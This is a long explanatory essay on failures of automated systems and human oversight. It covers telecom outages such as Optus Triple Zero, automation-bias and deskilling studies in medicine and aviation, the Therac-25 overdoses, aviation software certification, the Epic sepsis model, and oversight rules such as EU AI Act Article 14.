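Rogers, a Canadian company, had divided a change to its network into seven phases. It first rated the work as high risk, but after the early phases succeeded, an algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth to low. In that phase, on July 8, 2022, staff removed a filter that limited the routing information reaching the core of the network. The core routers had no limit of their own, and they crashed. More than 12 million customers lost service, some for longer than a day. An independent review for the Canadian regulator found that staff relied on the same core to manage the network, and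 took about 14 hours to reach the error logs that revealed the cause. The earlier phases had not removed that filter, so their success was poor evidence that the sixth was low risk.

A limit on each router would have helped Rogers, but it isn't enough by itself. In an analysis of Optus's 2023 outage, Gregory reports the company's explanation that routing updates from an international network exceeded a preset safety limit on about 90 key routers, which then disconnected themselves. Like Facebook's address servers, the routers all followed a reasonable rule at the same time.

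In October 2025 Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, had a large outage that began with automated software rather than a change by an engineer. The software constantly updates the list of internet addresses for one of the company's main databases, and three copies of it run independently in case one fails. On October 19 one copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but it had fallen so far behind that by the time it applied the list, it replaced a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the list that had just been applied, leaving the database with no address.

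The software could not repair the record, so engineers repaired it by hand in under three hours. By then other services had built up such a backlog that full recovery took until the following afternoon. The extra copies, meant to improve reliability, created the conflict. The rollback happened because the program relied on an outdated check, whereas a rollback by a person would at least have been deliberate.

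### The Optus emergency-call failure

Australians dial 000 (Triple Zero) for police, fire or ambulance. On September 18, 2025, many Optus customers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales could not get through for about 14 hours, although their ordinary calls worked. Optus commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott and published it that December. A Senate inquiry reported in September 2026.

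Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, which filter network traffic. The first 15 upgrades had gone well, and the next was at the Regency Park exchange in South Australia. According to an account of Schott's findings published by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, this type of firewall did not normally need to be isolated from traffic, and the six previous upgrades of the same type had been done without isolation. An Optus engineer nevertheless chose to isolate this one "to err on the side of caution".

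Isolating the firewall was safe only if someone first diverted the traffic, and the instructions to Nokia did not clearly include that step. Nokia then picked a 2022 procedure that also lacked it, although it had used a newer one at the same exchange weeks earlier. Nobody caught the omission in three peer reviews. Nokia rated the change as having "no impact", so it skipped a deeper engineering review. As at Rogers, the earlier successes involved different work, so they did not show that this change was safe.

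Shortly after midnight Nokia locked the gateway, the equipment that set up calls through the exchange. Ordinary calls failed briefly until phones automatically registered with other gateways. An emergency call needs a new registration each time, and the phone must select another gateway, another company's network or another radio technology to try. Of 605 emergency calls, 84 connected by another path within Optus, 66 connected through its competitors Telstra or TPG, and 455 failed.

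Australian phones are supposed to switch to any available network if they can't attach to their own. Schott could not fully explain why so few did. One likely reason is that the phones still had an Optus signal. Another is a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying before it looks for another network. Other companies set it to between 150 and 600 seconds. Optus had cut it from 600 to 10 because some Google phones could not redial Triple Zero after a failed call, and the shorter setting seems to have made switching less likely. Some phones also spent time looking for 3G networks that had closed. Even successful calls on Samsung phones often took 40 to 60 seconds to connect.

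The warnings began almost immediately. The table combines Schott's findings with the timeline from Optus's evidence to the Senate, as reported in Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage*.

| Time | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12:17 to about 12:50 am | Nokia and Optus each opened a ticket about failing calls | Nokia put its alert down to the planned work, and neither company investigated further |
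| After the lock | Routine checks showed call failures rising | The engineers missed the rise |
| From 10:13 am | At least five customers reported that they couldn't reach Triple Zero | Call-centre staff followed a script and did not escalate |
| From 1:15 pm | The South Australian ambulance service called Optus | Optus tested emergency calls and declared a major incident at 1:51 pm |

Nokia unlocked the gateway at 2:31 pm. The rollback took minutes once somebody had asked for it.

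Optus monitored emergency calls as a national total, so a failure in a few regions hardly showed. Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, also missed the problem. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* quotes Telstra's explanation that 66 extra calls over 14 hours were "not discernible". When Optus asked for a list of failed calls so it could check on the callers, Nokia found none in the exchange's data because the calls had never reached the part of the network that normally records them.

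Optus therefore first told the government that about ten calls might have failed. That evening it found 100 affected customers and began phoning them, and it learned of the first deaths during those calls. Its chief executive heard about the deaths the next morning.

The number of deaths linked to the outage is still uncertain. Early reports gave four, and the *Opening Statement* of DITRDCSA, the government department responsible for communications, gave three. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that Optus ultimately put the number at two and that coroners were still investigating in September 2026. A person whose death is linked to a failed call might have died even if the call had connected.

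Schott counted at least ten mistakes and attributed them to carelessness and poor discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post by a software engineer, objects that the upgrade engineers correctly followed a procedure that three colleagues had approved. The post goes too far in denying that anyone broke the process, since Optus's own chief executive says in Information Age's *Deadly wrong Optus grilled over fatal Triple Zero outage* that "control steps were not followed". But the post's main criticism is fair, because Schott's report does not explain why Nokia chose the 2022 procedure. Blaming careless engineers also draws attention away from the timer and the national monitoring, which were design decisions that would have hidden or worsened anyone's mistakes.

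### Why the average can look good

Suppose a network handles 50 million calls on a day when 455 emergency calls fail. If every other call connects, the network's success rate is still 99.999%, because the average gives an emergency call the same weight as any other.

For a caller who depended on the locked gateway, emergency service was down for 853 minutes, more than 160 years' worth of the five-nines allowance. The annual figure also doesn't show how downtime is spread. A network could use up its 5.3 minutes a year in ten-second gaps, and almost everyone whose call failed could redial. Or it could work perfectly for 160 years and then fail for 14 hours. Both have the same availability, but the second is far more dangerous to someone who has a heart attack during the outage.

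Automatic rerouting probably also made the Optus failure last longer. It restored ordinary calls, so only emergency callers were left to notice the fault, and they had little time to report it. If ordinary calls had stayed down too, thousands of customers would have complained and Optus would have had to respond.

Monitoring calls by region and type would reduce this problem, as would software that regularly places test emergency calls through each gateway. Such a test could have exposed the fault within minutes of the lock, before most of the 455 callers had dialled. Optus (2026) says it has expanded automated call testing. In July 2026 the Australian regulator took the company to court, alleging that it breached two emergency-call obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026).

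A later nationwide outage, at Telstra on July 8, 2026, affected more than 600 emergency calls, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*. Another Optus outage, on September 11, lasted 76 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026), and blocked 46 emergency calls, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). This outage was far shorter than 14 hours, but it also disrupted ordinary calls, which makes an outage much easier to notice.

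## Why supervisors miss machine errors and what helps

The pilots of Air France 447 had to take over when the speed readings failed, just as the aircraft became hardest to fly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the general problem 26 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing mainly on examples from industrial plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and operators no longer do the everyday work that kept them in practice.

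An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control the plant like a beginner. People also take over mostly when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but someone taking over in an emergency may have only seconds.

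Watching for rare faults is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, as an autopilot did near Paris in 2012 when it raised the nose while the speed fell. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no reliable way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

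Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they almost never have to act. The argument is persuasive about the direction of these effects but doesn't give their size, which determines whether a supervisor is worth having.

### When a supervisor does more harm than good

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A supervisor catches and corrects a share *d* of those errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. The share of cases that end badly is then

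*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The table uses a machine that errs in 1% of cases and a supervisor who wrongly overrides 0.5% of its correct outputs.

| | Machine errors left | Errors the supervisor adds | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine alone | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% |
| Supervisor catches 80% | 0.20% | 0.50% | 0.70% |
| Supervisor catches 33% | 0.67% | 0.50% | 1.17% |

The supervisor helps only if *ed* exceeds (1 − *e*)*f*, which here means catching more than 49.5% of the errors. As the machine improves, the supervisor must catch a larger share of its errors. If the machine erred in only 0.1% of cases, even a supervisor who caught every error would make things worse, because the wrongful overrides would outnumber the errors by five to one.

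The model treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If a wrongful override does a tenth as much harm as a machine error, the supervisor in the table has to catch only about 5% of errors to be useful. The model also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but people who try harder to catch errors usually override more correct outputs too, and people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. It leaves out the time checking takes. Because it counts each case separately, it also leaves out the value of a supervisor who notices that a machine has begun to fail on every case and switches it off.

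### Experiments on attention and advice

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simple computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software looked for system faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

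After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whichever software they had. The complacency in this experiment therefore seems to come from how people divide their attention between tasks. That matters for doctors and pilots, who nearly always have other things to do. The single-task result doesn't contradict the half-hour limit Bainbridge described, because the sessions lasted only half an hour.

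Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists would accept bad advice. According to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a product in clinical use would be, and the radiologists' answers affected no patient. The experiment is good evidence that experts can be misled, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic.

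Experience may protect people more than those results imply. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in arteries), with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

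A machine can also mislead supervisors by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a test in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. If *d* fell by that much in the example above, the total would rise from about 0.8% to 1.1%, and the supervisor would go from helping to doing harm. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, though, so the effect in ordinary screening could be smaller, or larger if rarer errors make readers less watchful.

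People may even act on advice they haven't accepted. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which breast imaging trainees saw wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. A hospital that checked only their ratings would have missed these changes.

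### Skills without the machine

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen. In one randomized trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. They compared procedures done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

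Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes the computer scientist Catherine Menon, who called the study's results the first real-world data that might indicate a loss of skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against blaming AI alone. His warning is fair because the study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall in detection. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to show whether cancer detection changed.

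A later trial did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used detection software. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, they were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the difference between the before and after rates almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each procedure.

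The two results are compatible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval in the Norwegian study includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The software had not helped those doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they tested doctors after removing the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Any loss may therefore be temporary, and may reflect less attention rather than less skill.

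Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. The crew of Air France 447 needed both kinds of skill.

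### What helps

Warning people about automation bias does not seem to be enough. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. In a more recent trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model. Doctors who received model output with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The course may still have reduced the effect, since the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

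Regular practice has better support, at least for keeping skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flying experience. Pilots who practise more may differ in other ways, but the result fits Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for a short time each shift.

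Some regulators already require practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status, or complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. They also take an operating test every year. American airline pilots need three take-offs and landings within 90 days. This maintains their handling of the aircraft but does little for the skills that Casner's pilots had trouble with. Practice can also harm the public. A doctor who switches off detection software to stay in practice will probably miss some adenomas, so recordings and simulators are a better place to start, although simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults.

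Another remedy is to have people judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own. This supports MASAI's rule of reading each image unaided first. But radiologists followed the same order with the older CAD software and still didn't find more cancers. Judging first probably helps only if people then take their disagreements with the machine seriously, and it uses up some of the time that automation saves.

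Organizations can also plant known errors among the real cases and count how many their staff catch. A reviewer who checks 50 outputs a day from a machine with a 1% error rate will meet a real error every two days on average, and one planted error a day would triple the number of errors the reviewer sees. With a hundred planted errors, an organization could also estimate *d* to within about ten percentage points, which few can do from real errors. Gan and Gan recommend including correct cases and recording false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

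Planting errors is a good way to measure supervision, but less clearly a way to improve it. The 1993 experiment suggests that changes in reliability keep people alert, but Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail more often would destroy the operator's trust in it. Staff should therefore know that some errors are planted, and someone has to remove those errors before they reach a patient or a live network. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

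Displays of uncertainty should direct attention to the cases that need it, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Sánchez prefers explicit uncertainty estimates to explanations generated after a prediction, because such explanations can increase trust without helping doctors tell right answers from wrong ones. An uncertainty estimate helps if the machine's errors are concentrated among its uncertain outputs. If the machine is often wrong with high confidence, the display will reassure people about cases they should check.

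Efforts to reduce false alarms need to consider the number of alarms as well as the share that are right. Sánchez describes a model, used by hundreds of American hospitals, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a check of 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of its alerts were right. The German breast-screening alert was right slightly less often, yet radiologists took it seriously, probably because they rarely saw it. The sepsis model flagged about one in six patients who did not have sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the patients who had it, and raising the threshold to reduce alarms would have made it miss even more.

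A second supervisor can help or hurt, depending on the rule for disagreements. In the earlier example, one supervisor who catches 80% of errors brings the total error rate down to 0.70%. If a second, equally good supervisor makes mistakes independently and either of them can override the machine, the rate rises to 1.03%, because together they catch more errors but also make nearly twice as many wrongful overrides. If both must agree to override, it falls to 0.36%.

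Requiring two people to agree is the wrong rule when an override is urgent and does little harm, such as calling off a landing. Two people's judgments are also seldom independent. Three peer reviews missed the same omission before the Optus outage, and the 2010 review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. The second person is more useful if they judge the case without knowing the first person's answer.

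### Faster and more general machines

A radiologist checks one output against one image, but an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps using other software, can produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person using an agent has to supervise it while pursuing their own goal, which resembles the divided attention in the 1993 experiment. Many agents also ask for permission so often that people stop reading the requests. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

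Gaube and colleagues add that a model's performance can change over time and that developers now release systems sooner after building them. Both make it harder for supervisors to learn where a machine tends to fail.

A general model can also leave out findings its user didn't ask about. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the dangerous finding nearly every time when asked to report everything significant, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. One flagship model in a wider set of seven was largely unaffected. An uncertainty display would not help here, because the model's answer about the nodule may be correct.

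A separate AI check with an open-ended instruction restored every missing finding in 24 test cases, though that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. It suggests giving some of the checking to a second machine that works independently of the first. But relying on a machine checker can leave staff less able to catch errors themselves. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organization with a better automatic checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, compared with 86.8% for one with a worse checker. The organization with the better checker had also stopped paying for routine practice, so when the checker first failed, its staff caught only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the other organization. These figures depend on invented costs, and the organization with the better checker still missed fewer errors over the long run. But the long-run average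 may be the wrong thing to minimize for a hospital or network that can't pause its work during a failure.

### Tasks that may be safer without an override

Bainbridge accepted that some failures happen too fast for anyone to handle. If a process can become dangerous within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

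Slower decisions may also be better made without a person. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the people and improve it where it was not. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. People who are less accurate than a machine can improve its results only if they know when to overrule it, and these doctors apparently did not.

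This is a serious argument against requiring a person's approval everywhere. It is strongest for narrow, frequent decisions where a machine's error rate in real use is known and lower than the rate at which people wrongly override it. Written cases can't establish a machine's error rate in a hospital. Assumptions about it can be very wrong, as they were for the sepsis model, which hospitals relied on before anyone outside the company had measured its performance. The 737 MAX crews also needed to override MCAS because its designers had misjudged how it would fail.

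People can still oversee a system without being able to override it in single cases. A hospital could let software clear scans by itself while somebody checks a random sample, follows up the patients and can switch the software off. This avoids most wrongful overrides and can reveal a fault that no doctor would notice from individual cases. But it reveals the fault only after some patients have received the wrong result, so it suits decisions that someone can still correct.

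## Testing, certification and the reporting of failures

Following up on a machine's results protects later patients only if someone connects the harm to the machine and can stop its use. With the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), this took more than a year and a half. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died of their injuries.

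### Six overdoses

The Therac-25 had two modes. In electron mode, it aimed a weak electron beam at the patient, and magnets spread the beam over the treated area. In X-ray mode, it fired a current about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. A filter then weakened the X-rays and evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong current came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient got an overdose.

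*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent radiation overdoses. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that one programmer had written, partly from older routines. The Therac-20 was later found to contain related bugs, but they had injured nobody because its interlocks still worked, so its good record had depended on the interlocks as well as the software.

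In its safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for that figure.

When the machine stopped, it often displayed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. One therapist reported about 40 minor dose-rate faults on some days. After many faults, the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, an operator tried to deliver the treatment five times because the display showed that the patient had received no dose. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

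AECL blamed a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its repair had made the system at least 100,000 times safer. In February 1986 AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. It gave the same answer a month later to a hospital in Tyler, Texas, and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on April 7, and four days later the machine overdosed another patient.

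The Tyler hospital's physicist and the operator worked out how to reproduce the fault. The operator had entered the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. If an operator finished the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, part of the software missed the change. The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different bug. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and a zero made the software skip a check of the turntable. Regulators in both countries then had clinics stop routine use until AECL added hardware safeguards.

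Such coding errors are unusual. Leveson and Turner found that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as a condition nobody thought to specify. Hardware backups would help with both kinds of error, but in *The Therac-25*, a later retrospective on the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls the backups that remain.

### How aviation certifies a system

An aircraft manufacturer starts by assessing how much harm each possible failure of a system would do. American and European regulators then require the more harmful failures to be rarer.

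| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Possible injuries and much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |

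The strictest figure comes from an old accident rate. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limits each to one occurrence per billion flight hours.

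Designers reach these rates with redundancy, but redundant channels, like spare network paths, can fail together. If two channels each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if they share just 1% of their failures, both will fail about once in ten million hours, a hundred times too often for a catastrophic failure. Regulators therefore also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

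Software gets different treatment because it doesn't wear out. The levels in the table determine how much checking a program needs. The industry standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They then trace the code back to the requirements to find any that serves none. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a warning depends on speed, altitude and flap position, testers have to vary each one separately.

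Tracing is good at finding code that departs from its requirements, but it can't show that the requirements are right. On the 737 MAX, MCAS moved the stabilizer as specified, but Boeing's assumptions about sensors and pilots were wrong.

### Three billion hours

Testing alone can't establish a failure rate of one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, three billion hours without a failure would be needed to put the upper bound that low. That would take one machine running day and night about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines about 340 years.

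Airline service doesn't provide enough hours either. Fourth-generation airliners made about 160 million flights in ten years, or perhaps 400 million hours. Even if every aircraft had carried identical software that never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about one failure in 130 million hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

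Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to record how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, then extrapolate. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that just finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The second is to have separate teams write several versions and take a vote among the versions' outputs. This works if the versions fail independently, but programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million test cases, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

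Testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But the test inputs would have to resemble the real ones, and someone would have to know the correct answer to each.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, criticized regulators for setting a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate and then accepting good engineering practice instead. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that this shifts the doubt to whether the simulation is right. Other engineers used the same argument to defend the regulators, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate the rate, regulators can only certify by good practice.

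Littlewood and Strigini are right that following a process is not evidence of a particular failure rate, and they found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help. The required failure rate is still useful in design because it forces manufacturers to add redundancy where a failure would be worst, but it shouldn't give anyone confidence that a new system has met it. That confidence has to come largely from the system's record in service, so reporting failures is part of the safety case.

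### Who reports, and who can order a change

The table compares American systems.

| | Who reports | Protection | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board | Courts can't use the board's conclusions in suits for damages | The FAA; the board only recommends |
| Confidential aviation reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew may report to NASA | NASA removes names, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days | The FAA |
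| Medical device reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report; doctors and patients may | A report is not an admission of fault | The FDA, which can order a recall, though most are voluntary |
| Network outage reports | Telecom companies must report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | The FCC keeps reports confidential | The FCC, through rules and penalties |

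A crash in December 1974 prompted aviation's confidential reporting system. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what an approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA has run one since 1976. Pilots find it easier to trust NASA with an admission because it doesn't regulate them.

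Keeping the investigator separate from the regulator matters for a similar reason. The investigators may find that the FAA approved something it shouldn't have, and the FAA could hardly be trusted to reach that conclusion itself. The drawback is that the FAA can decline the board's recommendations.

Device failures are harder to recognise in medicine because the harm they cause can look like illness. The first Therac-25 patient told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was not possible. Her oncologist first attributed the reddened skin to her disease or a normal reaction, and she continued to be treated with the machine. At the time, only manufacturers and importers had to report device failures. Leveson and Turner cite an estimate by congressional auditors that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that devices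 caused in hospitals. A 1990 law extended the duty to hospitals, but records on surgical robots show that many malfunctions still go unreported. Cases where software misses a tumour are probably reported even less often, since a doctor who also missed it has no reason to suspect a fault.

Outages are easier to detect and count, although the failed emergency calls at Optus did not appear in the usual records. In the United States, the main weakness of outage reporting is secrecy. Kuhn could analyse the outages of 1992–1994 because the reports were public at the time. Since 2004 the FCC has treated such reports as confidential, mainly for security reasons, so outside researchers can no longer easily repeat the study. Aviation has a better model, because it protects people who report failures and also publishes the lessons.

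### A sepsis alert without an outside test

Hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, without FDA review and before anyone outside the company had tested it. Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

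Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an area under the curve of 0.63. The more damaging result was that the model identified only 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time, the ones an alert could help. They made up 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

A later study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, suggests why the scores had looked better than they were. They tested the model on about 77,000 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they used scores from the whole stay, 0.62 when they used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and about 0.5 when they used only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from data that doctors had created because they already suspected an infection.

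Performance also depends on the hospital. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) found values from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. In 2022 Epic released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. This is sensible, but it makes one hospital's test results even less useful for predicting how the model will perform at another.

An alert that predicts poorly can still be useful in the right workflow. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to usual care or to care in which the Epic alert also went to a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so the pharmacist may account for much of the improvement. Hospitals needed studies of both the model's accuracy and its effect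 on care before they adopted it.

### When the software learns

Learned models make it harder to trace requirements to code. No line of a neural network's code corresponds to "recognize a runway", because the behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Running every line is also a much weaker test than it is for ordinary software. A network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every input, so a test on one photograph can run almost all the code without showing much about how the network will handle another. Evidence that the model meets its requirements has to come from the training data and from tests on inputs like those it will receive in service, and retraining the model can invalidate that evidence.

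EASA sorts AI into three levels: assistance to people, teaming with them, and advanced automation. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which cover the first two levels. Its approach supplements code tracing with "learning assurance", in which developers define the conditions of use, show that the data cover them, and test how well the model generalizes.

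The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. Existing methods are much easier to adapt to learned AI, because every aircraft carries the version that engineers tested. The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses and build on that experience.

The FDA has gone furthest in allowing changes. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that lists future modifications and the tests each must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can, for example, retrain its software for a new scanner and release it without another application. This is a reasonable way to handle foreseeable changes, but the company still runs the tests, so it would be safer if outsiders checked the results.

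### Article 14

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Suppliers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
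- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
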